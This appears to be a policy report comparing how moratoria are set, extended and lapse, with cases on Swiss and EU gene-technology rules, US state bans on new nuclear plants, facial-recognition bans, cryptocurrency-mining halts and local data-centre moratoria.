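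If the moratorium had lapsed, anyone wanting to plant modified maize would still have needed a federal licence under the Gene Technology Act, and would have had to show in three stages that the plant was safe for the environment. The phrase "legal vacuum" therefore exaggerates the effect of letting the moratorium expire. The federal ethics committee, EKAH (2025), pointed out that this step-by-step procedure is already based on risk, and that parliament could apply it to every kind of genetic engineering. Switzerland did lack detailed rules for growing modified and conventional crops side by side, and an easier route to approval for edited plants.

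### The special law and the failed initiative

The government put its draft law out for consultation in April 2025. Every edited plant would need an environmental risk assessment, done in Switzerland or abroad, unless regulators had already judged a comparable plant safe. The plant would also have to benefit farming, the environment or consumers, and its products would have to be recognizable to shoppers.

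Neither side liked the draft law. In *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien (Züchtungstechnologiengesetz; NZTG)* (2025), the Green Party (GRÜNE Schweiz) rejected it because the party regards gene editing as genetic engineering like any other. In *Vernehmlassung Züchtungstechnologiengesetz NZTG* (2025), the industry association scienceindustries called for a fresh start and warned that a separate Swiss approach would isolate the country. The federal biosafety committee (EFBS, 2025) thought the timing was poor because the European Union had not settled its own rules, and feared that the law would not make anything easier in practice.

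The EU settled its rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament gave its final approval. Edited plants that are equivalent to conventionally bred ones will be exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms, although their seed must carry a label. Plants with more complex edits will still need a risk assessment. The Swiss draft has no exempt category, so it would be stricter than the law in the surrounding countries. In its explanatory report, the Swiss government expected trade barriers under both the existing Swiss rules and the proposed ones.

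In mid-June 2026, naturalsciences.ch still described the law as a work in progress, although the target for sending the bill to parliament had passed. In September, Studer wrote that Switzerland had missed the opportunity, and that a separate path would make it harder for breeders and researchers to exchange plant material.

Opponents of gene editing had meanwhile tried to take the decision back to the voters. Their Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative (2025), or food protection initiative, sought to define edited organisms as genetically modified in the constitution. Campaigners filed it on 27 February 2026 and, in StopOGM's *Initiative « Pour des aliments sans OGM » déposée le 27 février 2026* (2026), called the number of signatures a clear message from the public.

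On 18 June, after recounts, the Federal Chancellery found about 96,200 valid signatures for the food safety initiative, 3,800 short of the threshold. According to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*, the campaigners said that local authorities had certified at least 5,000 more, enough to qualify, and filed a criminal complaint over the missing signatures. They also announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, as La Télé's *Initiative pour la protection des aliments échoue* (2026) reported. Unless the court sides with them, the initiative will not reach the ballot.

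### A repeated choice or a postponed one?

One can read these twenty-five years as a democracy repeatedly making the same choice. Voters approved the ban against the advice of their government. In 2009 every canton and all the farmers' organizations supported the first extension, and the government saw no urgent need for the crops among producers or consumers. Nearly 80% of those who voted in the lower house backed the fifth extension. A country that doesn't want a crop loses little by banning it for another few years, and parliament can change its mind each time the ban is due to expire.

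One can also read the extensions as a way of never deciding. They suited people who wanted a permanent ban, people who wanted better rules first and people who wanted to postpone the debate. Parliament did not have to tell farmers that the ban was permanent or tell the public that planting would begin. When the research programme removed one reason for waiting, Parliament could cite another.

The first reading fits the older modified crops, but low demand explains the delay over gene editing much less well. Parliament asked for rules on edited plants and gave the government a deadline, and researchers and industry groups have pressed for those rules since. For edited plants, the 2025 extension gave the government more time for a decision that was already late.

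### Plant research and seed companies

The research exemption kept field trials legal, but few scientists used it. Beat Keller of the University of Zurich tested wheat carrying extra genes for resistance to mildew, a fungal disease, in trials that began in 2008. For years he was the only researcher in Switzerland field-testing such plants, according to UZH News.

It is hard to say how much of this the moratorium caused. Activists damaged the wheat trial in its first year, and permits and security make any such trial expensive. Still, a ban on selling the resulting crops removes a reason to pay for one. A university can justify a trial by what it learns about plant genes, but a breeding company needs a variety it can eventually sell.

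Large seed companies could work around the ban more easily, because Switzerland is a small part of their market. Syngenta, which has its headquarters there, is applying gene editing to its own hybrid varieties, mainly maize and soybean, and would like the country to catch up. Schuller reported in *Gentech* that Swiss Food, a platform run by Bayer and Syngenta, welcomed the new EU rules as an adjustment to scientific reality. These statements don't show how much investment Switzerland lost because of the moratorium.

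### Peru and the European Union

Peru chose a longer term from the start. In December 2011 it imposed a ten-year ban on importing or producing living modified organisms for release into the environment. Peru has a great many native varieties of potato and maize, and the government was to use the decade to record that diversity, build laboratories and train people to regulate the technology. Imports for food, feed and processing remained legal, as did research in closed facilities. The ban covered open field trials, which the Swiss moratorium exempted, so researchers in Peru could gather less local evidence about how the crops behave.

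Peru's environment ministry completed surveys of several crops, including maize and potato. In January 2021, eleven months before the ten-year moratorium was due to end, Peru extended it to the end of 2035, a longer period than the original term. The first ten years had been enough time for much of the survey work, but not for an agreement to allow planting. Starting with a longer term than Switzerland's five years evidently did not prevent an extension.

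The European Union stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998, without passing a law or setting an end date. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to do so. Companies could still submit applications, but they didn't know when approvals would resume and had no moratorium law to challenge.

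The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The EU's labelling and tracing rules began to apply in April 2004, and a month later the EU ended the halt by approving imports of a modified sweet maize from Syngenta. The trade panel did not rule until 2006, when it found that the halt had caused undue delay, and it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The dispute put pressure on the EU, but the five governments had also got the rules they had asked for, so it is hard to attribute the end of the halt to the complaint alone.

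The biotechnology association EuropaBio said in 2005 that field trials in the EU had declined significantly during the halt, and predicted that Swiss research would suffer in the same way. EuropaBio had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a company has less reason to test a crop when it doesn't know whether regulators will ever process its application. Even after the EU resumed approvals, few modified crops were grown there. Most of the later approvals were for imports, and since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, which more than half of them did that year.

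## New nuclear power stations in US states: bans with a condition and no date

California's ban on new nuclear power stations has lasted since 1976 without renewal because it has no end date, unlike the Swiss crop ban, which politicians had to renew every few years. It continues until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. At least ten other states adopted similar conditions, and more than half of the eleven have since dropped them.

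### California's condition

Operators must regularly replace a reactor's fuel, and the spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. In the 1970s they kept it in pools of water beside the reactor. They had built the pools for short-term storage because they expected to reprocess the fuel, but the reprocessing industry did not develop as planned. A plant whose pool filled up would have to shut down.

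California's legislature responded by amending its energy planning law. The amendment, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, bars the California Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste. The law exempted four reactors, including the two at Diablo Canyon, which began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986.

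Ending the ban under its own terms takes three steps:

1. A federal agency approves a method of permanent disposal.
2. The Energy Commission finds that this has happened and that the technology has been demonstrated, and reports its finding to the legislature.
3. The legislature has 100 legislative days to object. If either house rejects the finding, the commission can reaffirm it, and legislators then need a new statute to overrule the commission.

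The state controls the last two steps but not the first, and federal regulators did not require the first step before licensing reactors. In 1977 an environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to stop issuing licences until there was a permanent disposal method. The NRC refused because it thought progress on disposal was good enough and temporary storage would be adequate in the meantime.

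California's Energy Commission had to tell the legislature by January 1978 whether it could make the finding, according to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. It could not, but it had more success with conditions it controlled. ELR's *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n* (1979) records that by March 1979 the commission's decisions had made two companion measures irrelevant to any reactor then proposed.

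Congress nearly settled the matter in 1982, when the Senate added a clause to a nuclear waste bill declaring that the bill satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the clause so that it would not affect a lawsuit over California's ban. The resulting law set up a federal disposal programme that was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical and legal problems, poor management and rising costs held the programme back. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission has still not made its finding, and the NRC has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

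California's 1976 bills required only that the federal government choose and accept a method of waste disposal, not that a repository be working, according to the legislative committee that proposed them. That condition was fairly modest, but neither the state nor the people who wanted to build reactors there could meet it themselves. A pause in advanced AI that lasted until scientists agreed the technology was safe would have a similar weakness.

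### Why the Supreme Court upheld the ban

The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the ban intruded on federal authority over nuclear power. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1983 (opinion on FindLaw).

The Court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. A state therefore may not halt construction on safety grounds, even if it promises to lift the halt once federal officials have dealt with its concerns. California said its concern was economic, because without permanent disposal, storage could fill up and force reactors to close, making the cost of nuclear electricity unpredictable. The Court accepted this as the law's purpose and declined to look for a hidden motive.

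The NRC's willingness to license reactors did not change the result, because a licence meant that a plant was safe to build, whether or not it was a sensible use of customers' money.

### Eleven states with a disposal condition

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts fourteen states that adopted some restriction on new reactors, starting with Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976. Some of these restrictions were unrelated to waste. Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval, and Minnesota bans new plants outright.

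The best survey of the conditions is *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006), a memo for Wisconsin legislators that identifies eleven states that required a finding about waste disposal. The table combines the memo's descriptions with later changes listed by the US Department of Energy, Brilliant Maps, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026).

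| State | Waste condition, and any vote required | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| California | Federally approved, demonstrated technology; legislature may reject the finding | Still in force |
| Connecticut | Federally approved technology | 2022: exemption for the site of its one operating plant |
| Illinois | Federally approved technology, or the legislature's approval of the plant | 2023: reactors up to 300 megawatts allowed; 2025: repealed |
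| Kentucky | Federally approved technology | 2017: repealed |
| Maine | Working disposal facility; statewide vote | No repeal reported |
| Massachusetts | Working disposal facility; statewide vote | No repeal reported |
| Montana | No reasonable chance of waste escaping; statewide vote | 2021: repealed |
| New Jersey | Safe disposal method that meets NRC standards | 2026: safe storage is enough |
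| Oregon | Licensed repository; statewide vote | No repeal reported |
| West Virginia | Disposal facility in operation for 24 months | 2022: repealed |
| Wisconsin | Facility with room for all the state's high-level waste | 2016: repealed |

None of these bans ended because its condition was met. Legislators in five states repealed their bans, and those in New Jersey replaced the condition with an easier one. The United States had no permanent repository for spent fuel at the time, so West Virginia, for example, could not have shown that one had operated for two years. The wording of the condition made little difference. Kentucky's law required an approved technology and Wisconsin's required a facility with enough room, and both states had to repeal their bans to end them.

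### Wisconsin and Illinois

Wisconsin enacted its ban on 2 May 1984, about a year after the Supreme Court's decision. The law, the Wisconsin Legislature's *1983 Wisconsin Act 401* (1984), opens with findings about economics. The first, that plants could have to shut down if their storage pools fill up, follows a sentence in the Court's opinion almost word for word, so the legislators evidently knew that an economic argument would survive a legal challenge.

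Wisconsin regulators could not approve a nuclear plant unless a waste disposal facility would be available and the plant was a better deal for customers than the alternatives. Unusually, the state accepted a facility outside the United States, so in principle a foreign repository could have met the first requirement without any federal decision.

Legislators introduced a repeal bill in October 2015. A committee backed it 13–0, and the state senate passed it 23–9 in February 2016, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 384* (2015). Governor Scott Walker, who called nuclear power a carbon-neutral alternative to fossil fuels, signed it on 1 April without having to show that the waste problem had been solved. The new law deleted both requirements and put advanced nuclear power ahead of natural gas and coal in the state's order of preference for new energy, according to the Wisconsin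 Legislative Council's *2015 Wisconsin Act 344*.

Illinois's ban, adopted in 1987, allowed a new plant if the federal government had approved a disposal technology or if the state legislature approved that particular plant. A developer could therefore proceed without federal approval of a disposal technology, but would still have had to spend money on a proposal before knowing how legislators would vote.

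Illinois eventually changed the general rule in two stages. In 2023 it allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third the capacity of a Diablo Canyon reactor. In 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, it repealed what remained of the rule. The size limit let legislators who were open to new designs vote for small reactors without voting for large ones. The limit had little to do with the original condition, since small reactors also produce spent fuel.

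### New Jersey and California in 2026

In April 2026 New Jersey replaced its disposal requirement with a requirement that waste be stored safely and in compliance with NRC rules. Operators already store spent fuel at their plants under NRC regulation, so a developer can meet the new condition without a repository. By mid-July Governor Mikie Sherrill had signed another law, which creates a process to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, as World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026) reported.

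California legislators considered two narrower changes but adopted neither. AB 1757 would have exempted reactors of 20 megawatts or less, according to California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). The Assembly's natural resources committee blocked it in April. AB 2647 would have exempted modern designs that the NRC licensed after 1 January 2005. Its author, Lisa Calderon, removed the exemption before the committee voted and turned the bill into a request for a study.

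Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker bill on 30 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess whether new reactors could help California meet its clean electricity goals at a reasonable cost. The commission must also recommend any changes to the ban. An earlier version set a July 2027 deadline, but a senate committee warned that this left too little time for a rigorous study.

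The study matters partly because the ban had discouraged state agencies from considering nuclear power, which limited what legislators could learn about the consequences of keeping the ban. Calderon said the agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling of how California could reach 100% clean electricity by 2045, although it met the legal definition of clean energy. The new law allows them to evaluate it despite the ban.

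### What the bans did to investment

California's ban had its clearest effect in the late 1970s, when utilities still had reactors planned. San Diego Gas & Electric had invested about $100 million in Sundesert, a proposed two-reactor plant in the desert. Attempts to exempt it from the 1976 law failed, the Energy Commission refused to let it go ahead, and the project ended in May 1978. An engineer who lost his job when a nuclear project was abandoned separately challenged the law in court.

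A new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one before filing its first notice with the state. A utility that continued would have had to spend millions more, hoping that federal officials would approve a disposal method or a court would strike down the ban before the utility needed its certificate. A federal trial court called further investment "an unreasonable risk" and found that the utilities would revive their plans if the ban and related rules ended.

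That finding is good evidence that the ban deterred investment. But the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not build in California again unless courts largely struck down the state's other certification rules. The Court thought California's lawyers read too much into this statement. Local opposition was another obstacle. In March 1978, voters in Kern County rejected a different nuclear project by 70% to 30%.

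Utilities also stopped ordering reactors in states without a ban. Electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast in the early 1970s, construction costs rose far above estimates, and utilities across the country cancelled dozens of reactors. Wisconsin's legislators cited cost overruns in other states as a reason for their ban. The state's utility regulator had already found it against the public interest for utilities to commit to more nuclear plants. When the Supreme Court upheld California's law, the New York Times ran a report headed "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban", which *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites.

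The repeals support the same conclusion. When Wisconsin lifted its ban, no major utility had approached the state about building a plant, the Associated Press (2016) reported. After Kentucky repealed its ban in 2017, its legislature did not consider further nuclear legislation for years, according to GAIN's *State Nuclear Policies* (2025). Existing plants also closed in states that had no waste-disposal condition. Owners closed plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was considered too expensive, according to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026).

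The bans therefore probably stopped or hastened the end of a few projects in the 1970s, and made little difference for most of the next four decades. They may matter more now that electricity demand is rising. New Jersey began seeking new reactors within months of changing its law, but federal support and demand from data centres may also have contributed. In California, no utility or independent power producer had shown any interest in building more reactors at their current cost, according to Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon (Insurance Journal, *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026). Southern California Edison supported the bill for a study, but that doesn't show it would pay for a reactor.

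### The case for keeping an unmet condition

Defenders of California's ban see its fifty years as a success. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), published by the Sierra Club, recalls that federal officials promised a way to dispose of nuclear waste soon so that construction could begin immediately, but California insisted on having it first. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigned against the 2026 bills, also stresses that safe disposal was always the condition for lifting the ban (*Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, Sierra Daily News).

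Supporters of the ban have a strong point about the promised disposal site. Legislators in 1976 doubted that it would be ready in time, and they were right. Every reactor the ban prevented would have added to the spent fuel now stored at power stations. If a condition is meant to stop people from acting on an optimistic forecast, the failure to meet it is no reason to drop it.

The condition ties the bans to waste disposal, however much else changes. States that repealed their bans did so because of rising electricity demand, climate goals and the hope of new industry. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that California's lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about meeting their clean energy goals. In 2022 they allowed Diablo Canyon to run for up to five more years and so produce more of the same waste. Christie replies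 that wind, solar and storage can meet the state's needs without new reactors.

That is a dispute about costs and alternatives, and federal approval of a disposal site would not settle it. The 1976 law also has no long-stop date that would require legislators to revisit it, so they can weigh waste against their other aims only if they choose to reopen it.

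## Facial recognition and cryptocurrency mining: time limits that ran out or became permanent

In 2020 California began a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. Unlike the state's nuclear ban, it had an end date, and it lapsed because the legislature did not renew it. Also in 2020, Amazon began a one-year halt on police use of its facial recognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. From late 2022, New York, British Columbia and Manitoba halted some new cryptocurrency mining, each with a time limit of two years or less. New York's halt lapsed, and British Columbia's became a permanent ban. Manitoba's was days from its second end date in April 2026 when legislators took up a new bill.

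### California's body camera ban

Facial recognition software measures a face in a photo or video and looks for a match in a database, such as police mugshots. In 2019 Phil Ting, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 1215 to ban its use in cameras that police officers wear or carry. The ban covered live identification and later searches of the footage, and officers could not ask another agency to run a search for them. CNN's *California lawmakers ban facial-recognition software from police body cams* reports that the ban did not apply to stationary cameras or to federal agencies such as the FBI.

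Ting originally wanted a permanent ban. Bloomberg Law reported that he agreed to a limit of seven years, and then three, after hearing from lawmakers who wanted to revisit the matter if the technology improved. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) attributes the time limit entirely to pressure from police agencies. Both accounts may be right, since sheriffs' associations opposed the bill and probably influenced some of the hesitant senators. Ting later said that the bill "only passed with a three year moratorium".

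The ban disrupted little police work involving body cameras. Ting said no officers in California were using the software on them, and Axon, a leading manufacturer, had already decided not to install it. But the law also covered handheld devices, which police around San Diego had used for years. At its peak, their programme had 1,300 phones and tablets, and officers made more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018, according to Voice of San Diego (2022). A police captain said that under the ban, officers had to drive people to the station to identify them.

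Legislators were supposed to learn during the three years whether the software had become good enough to use. The evidence they had by 2023 was mixed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023) describes a 2019 federal study of 189 programs, which found that people of colour were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be wrongly identified. It also cites a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that tested body cameras and found error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was moving. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, replied that federal tests now showed that the 100 best programs were more than 99.5% accurate for Black and white men and women alike.

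Those results are consistent, because the federal tests use clear images, while body cameras have wide-angle lenses that distort faces and move with the officers wearing them. Legislators couldn't settle the question because they had no test of current software on real body camera footage and no agreement on how accurate the software had to be.

They also knew little about how much the ban had hindered the police. Staff of the state senate's public safety committee found no evidence that it had significantly hampered law enforcement in its first two years. But none of the police agencies that Voice of San Diego surveyed had tracked how many scans led to arrests or prosecutions, so the finding is weaker support for the ban than it seems.

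### Two votes short

In February 2022 Senator Steven Bradford introduced Senate Bill 1038, which would have made the ban permanent. About two dozen state and local governments had restricted facial recognition by 2021, but many then backed away from those restrictions, citing a rise in crime during the pandemic. The California State Sheriffs' Association opposed Bradford's bill, and its lobbyist called it shortsighted to ban tools that could help officers deal with mass shootings and shop thefts. At the last minute Bradford offered to extend the ban by three years instead.

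The bill failed in the senate on 26 May 2022, although 19 senators supported it and nine opposed it (FastDemocracy, *SB 1038*, 2022). A bill needs 21 votes to pass the 40-seat senate, so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

Two of the senators who abstained, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, had supported the original ban. Jones's office said he abstained "because the studies are still pending". Because the ban had an end date, abstaining until the studies were finished helped it expire. In an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), facial recognition software had wrongly matched Jones, Hueso and Bradford to people who had been arrested.

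The ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. None of the San Diego area agencies in the survey had immediate plans to bring the software back, though none ruled it out. A new ordinance in the city of San Diego would require the police to publish a policy and an impact report, hold local meetings and win a city council vote before bringing the software back. The ordinance exempted officers working on federal task forces.

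Legislators then tried both to restore the ban and to replace it with lasting rules:

- Assembly Bill 1034 would have restored the ban. A committee cut its term from ten years to three so that legislators could review advances in the technology. More than 20 law enforcement organizations opposed the bill, and it stalled in the senate in September 2023.
- Assembly Bill 642, by Ting, would have allowed police to use facial recognition under minimum standards. It stopped in an Assembly committee in 2023.
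- Assembly Bill 1814, also by Ting, would have prevented police from arresting or searching anyone solely because of a match. The Assembly passed it 70–0, and it died in a senate committee in August 2024.

The third bill failed even though the state's police chiefs supported it. Dozens of civil liberties groups opposed it because they thought such a modest rule would legitimize the technology. One of them, Oakland Privacy, objected that the bill would still have let police scan faces live on the street or pick people out of a protest. In *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder (2024) celebrated the bill's defeat on behalf of the ACLU and called for a ban.

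These groups preferred no rules to weak ones, and the police preferred no rules to a ban, so both sides could accept the lapse. Ting, who had first sought a permanent ban, told Government Technology in 2023 that there were now "no safeguards". The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814* (2024) found that only a few narrow restrictions on police use remained.

### Amazon's halt, and Axon's

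In June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. The company said this might "give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to the Sun Journal.

Congress had passed no such rules by May 2021, when Amazon extended its fixed-term halt until further notice, as Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. The company needed no one else's agreement to do this, gave no reason, and did not say what would end the halt. Its original explanation had implied that the halt would last until Congress legislated, but the 2021 announcement did not commit Amazon to that.

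Amazon's pause probably cost the company little and did not stop police from using facial recognition. Microsoft and IBM also paused sales to police in 2020, but most departments bought from lesser-known firms, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*. BuzzFeed found in 2021 that 140 state and local agencies in California alone had used or tried software from one such firm, Clearview AI.

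More than six years after Amazon gave Congress a year to act, some members are still trying to pass a moratorium. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that three representatives and two senators reintroduced a bill on 25 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and make federal grants to states depend on matching state bans. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the federal halt would continue until Congress explicitly authorized a system. A deadlocked Congress would therefore leave the halt in place.

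A company can end its own pause just as easily. Axon gave up facial recognition in 2019 on the advice of its AI ethics board, saying the technology was not yet reliable enough. It kept testing the software in the laboratory, and in December 2025 it began a trial on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The software looked for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. Officers did not learn of any matches during their patrols, because staff analysed the results later at the station, the Associated Press reported.

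Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that the software had become significantly more accurate and was ready for a real-world trial. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so that others could check them. The company had set a reasonable condition for ending its pause, but it also judged whether the condition had been met. Friedman could no longer object as a board member, because he and seven others had resigned from the board in 2022 over a plan for a drone armed with a Taser. The trial does address the gap in the Californian debate by testing current software on moving cameras.

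### New York's halt on mining permits

Cryptocurrency mining creates digital coins such as bitcoin. In the most common method, called proof of work, computers compete to solve a calculation. The winner adds the latest transactions to a shared record and earns new coins. A miner with more machines has a better chance of winning, so mining uses a great deal of electricity, and some miners have taken over old power plants to supply it.

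New York tried to stop cryptocurrency mining at fossil-fuel power plants from spreading. On 22 November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that halted new and renewed air pollution permits for plants that house mining operations for two years, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the law. Hochul said she supported the bitcoin industry and that miners could still use renewable energy, WSKG reported.

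The law also required the state's environmental regulator to study the industry by 22 November 2023. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the required topics included the amount and sources of miners' electricity, their greenhouse gas emissions and how these affected the state's climate targets, and their effects on water. The planned schedule was better than Switzerland's because it would have given New York's legislators a year to read the results and decide what to do.

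The study was still unfinished a month before the halt was due to end, as Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). The halt lapsed on 22 November 2024. The regulator published a draft of the study in May 2025, eighteen months after the study's deadline and six months after the halt lapsed. Legislators had set separate dates for the study and the halt, and the study's delay did not extend the halt.

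The draft also suggests that the halt covered only a small part of the industry. According to a summary in *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*, eleven operators used about 7.7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, taking 6.1 from the grid and generating 1.6 at their own sites. The halt applied to on-site generation from fossil fuels, so at most about a fifth of the electricity came from plants it was meant to restrict. Miners also accounted for about 28% of the new demand in large connection requests pending with the state's grid operator in March 2024, and the halt did not prevent any of them from seeking a connection.

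The operator most directly affected, Greenidge Generation, fought the state and kept mining. It runs a former coal plant, now gas-fired, in the Finger Lakes region and began mining bitcoin there about four years before the halt ended. The regulator refused to renew its air permit. According to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit*, a later decision in the regulator's own proceedings found that the halt and the required study both supported this refusal. But in November 2024, days before the halt lapsed, a court rejected the state's effort to close the plant (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine*).

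### British Columbia and Manitoba

The Canadian provinces were mainly worried about running short of electricity. In December 2022 British Columbia suspended miners' new requests to connect to the grid for eighteen months. It wanted to keep the power for electric vehicles, heat pumps and industries switching from fossil fuels, according to Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro suspends new crypto mining connections due to extreme electricity use*. The province said the suspension affected 21 projects that had requested a total of 1,403 megawatts, more than the capacity of one of the large reactors at California's Diablo Canyon.

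Conifex Timber, a forestry company that had planned to expand into cryptocurrency mining, challenged the suspension in court. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed the case, finding that the government had acted reasonably.

The permanent policy was not ready as the 18 months neared their end. In spring 2024 the province amended its utilities law to let the cabinet regulate electricity for cryptocurrency mining. It also extended the suspension by regulation from 18 months to 36, to December 2025, according to the Government of British Columbia. The extra time was to develop the policy and consult people about it.

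This time the government decided before the deadline, announcing in October 2025 that it would permanently ban new cryptocurrency mining connections to the grid of BC Hydro, the public utility (Government of British Columbia, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025) reported that the government preferred to give the electricity to customers such as mines and natural gas facilities because they brought more jobs and revenue. The government did not ban AI data centres, but it would limit their power.

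New York's study concerned pollution, which a mining company could reduce by changing its energy source. British Columbia objected that miners created few jobs compared with other customers for the same electricity. Waiting would not have resolved that objection, because more efficient mining computers would not create many more jobs.

Manitoba's pause began in much the same way on 28 November 2022, when the provincial government ordered Manitoba Hydro, its public utility, to stop accepting new requests from cryptocurrency miners. The province's 37 existing operations could continue, according to CTV News' *Manitoba suspends new cryptocurrency operations, citing high energy demand*. The finance minister, Cameron Friesen, said the province could not simply build dams for anyone who wanted power, because the last one, with its transmission line, had cost $13 billion.

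Manitoba Hydro (2022) announced that it had refunded the security deposits of applicants whose requests it had suspended. The refunds made waiting cheaper, but they made it easier for applicants to give up and look elsewhere. There is little evidence of how many did. Companies that already had a connection were better off, because they could keep mining while the halt kept new competitors off the local grid.

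The first pause was due to end on 30 April 2024, according to CoinDesk (2022). The province had elected a new government by then, but that government issued another directive extending the pause until 30 April 2026. According to the Government of Manitoba, the order covered new requests and any earlier ones that had not yet led to a signed agreement. Manitoba Hydro (2024) said the two years would allow time to "prepare a long-term solution".

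On 22 April 2026, eight days before the second deadline, a committee of the legislature was still hearing from miners about Bill 20, which would amend the law governing the utility. *The Standing Committee on Social and Economic Development* (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba, 2026) lists the speakers, who included the owners of Gator Mining, a company with several sites in the province. The minister, Adrien Sala, told the committee that the government was responding to activities that used very large amounts of power continuously, often when the grid was under the greatest strain. CKOM reported that Quebec's utility had instead applied to charge miners and data centres roughly double what other large customers paid. A higher price can discourage mining without a ban or an end date.

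### Who could extend each halt

In all five cases, the work was unfinished at the first end date. The cases differed in who could grant more time.

| Halt | First term | What was meant to be ready | Who could extend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, police body cameras | 3 years from January 2020 | Evidence on whether the technology had improved | Both houses of the legislature, with the governor's approval | Lapsed on 1 January 2023 |
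| Amazon, police use of Rekognition | 1 year from June 2020 | Federal rules | Amazon | Extended until further notice in May 2021 |
| New York, air permits for mining | 2 years from November 2022 | Environmental study | Both houses of the legislature, with the governor's approval | Lapsed in November 2024; draft study in May 2025 |
| British Columbia, mining connections | 18 months from December 2022 | Permanent policy | Cabinet | Extended to December 2025; permanent ban announced in October 2025 |
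| Manitoba, mining connections | 17 months from November 2022 | Long-term solution | Provincial government | Extended to April 2026; bill in committee that month |

Both halts that needed a new law lapsed, while the three that a single body could extend continued. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and Switzerland is an exception, since its parliament has extended the crop moratorium five times. In California, the senators who wanted a renewal outnumbered its opponents but still needed the votes of two undecided colleagues. A cabinet or a company that is unsure can extend a halt while it decides.

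The difference between the two kinds of government is also smaller than it appears in the table. British Columbia's legislature gave the cabinet its power over mining in 2024, and a Canadian cabinet usually has a majority in the legislature anyway. Opponents of British Columbia's halt had one opportunity to defeat it in the legislature, during the debate on the cabinet's new powers, while opponents in California had another opportunity at each renewal.

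Decision-makers who can act alone do not always prolong a pause. Axon used this power to resume testing, and Amazon could resume sales to police with another short announcement. British Columbia's cabinet made its halt permanent because it had other uses for the electricity, but a cabinet that wanted miners' business could have let the halt expire. This power also made official end dates less informative for companies. In 2024, a miner in British Columbia knew that the suspension was due to expire in December 2025, but that the cabinet could extend it again. Companies hoping to sell facial recognition to Californian police had a more reliable date. After the senate rejected the renewal in May 2022, they had seven months to prepare, and only another vote could have kept the ban in place.

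## Data centres: local moratoria and their renewals, 2025 to 2026

Data centres house the servers that run AI and other online services, and large ones use a great deal of electricity. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of American cities and counties stopped considering proposals for new ones while they wrote zoning rules. Most of these moratoria are short and have an end date, so local boards have repeatedly had to decide whether to extend them.

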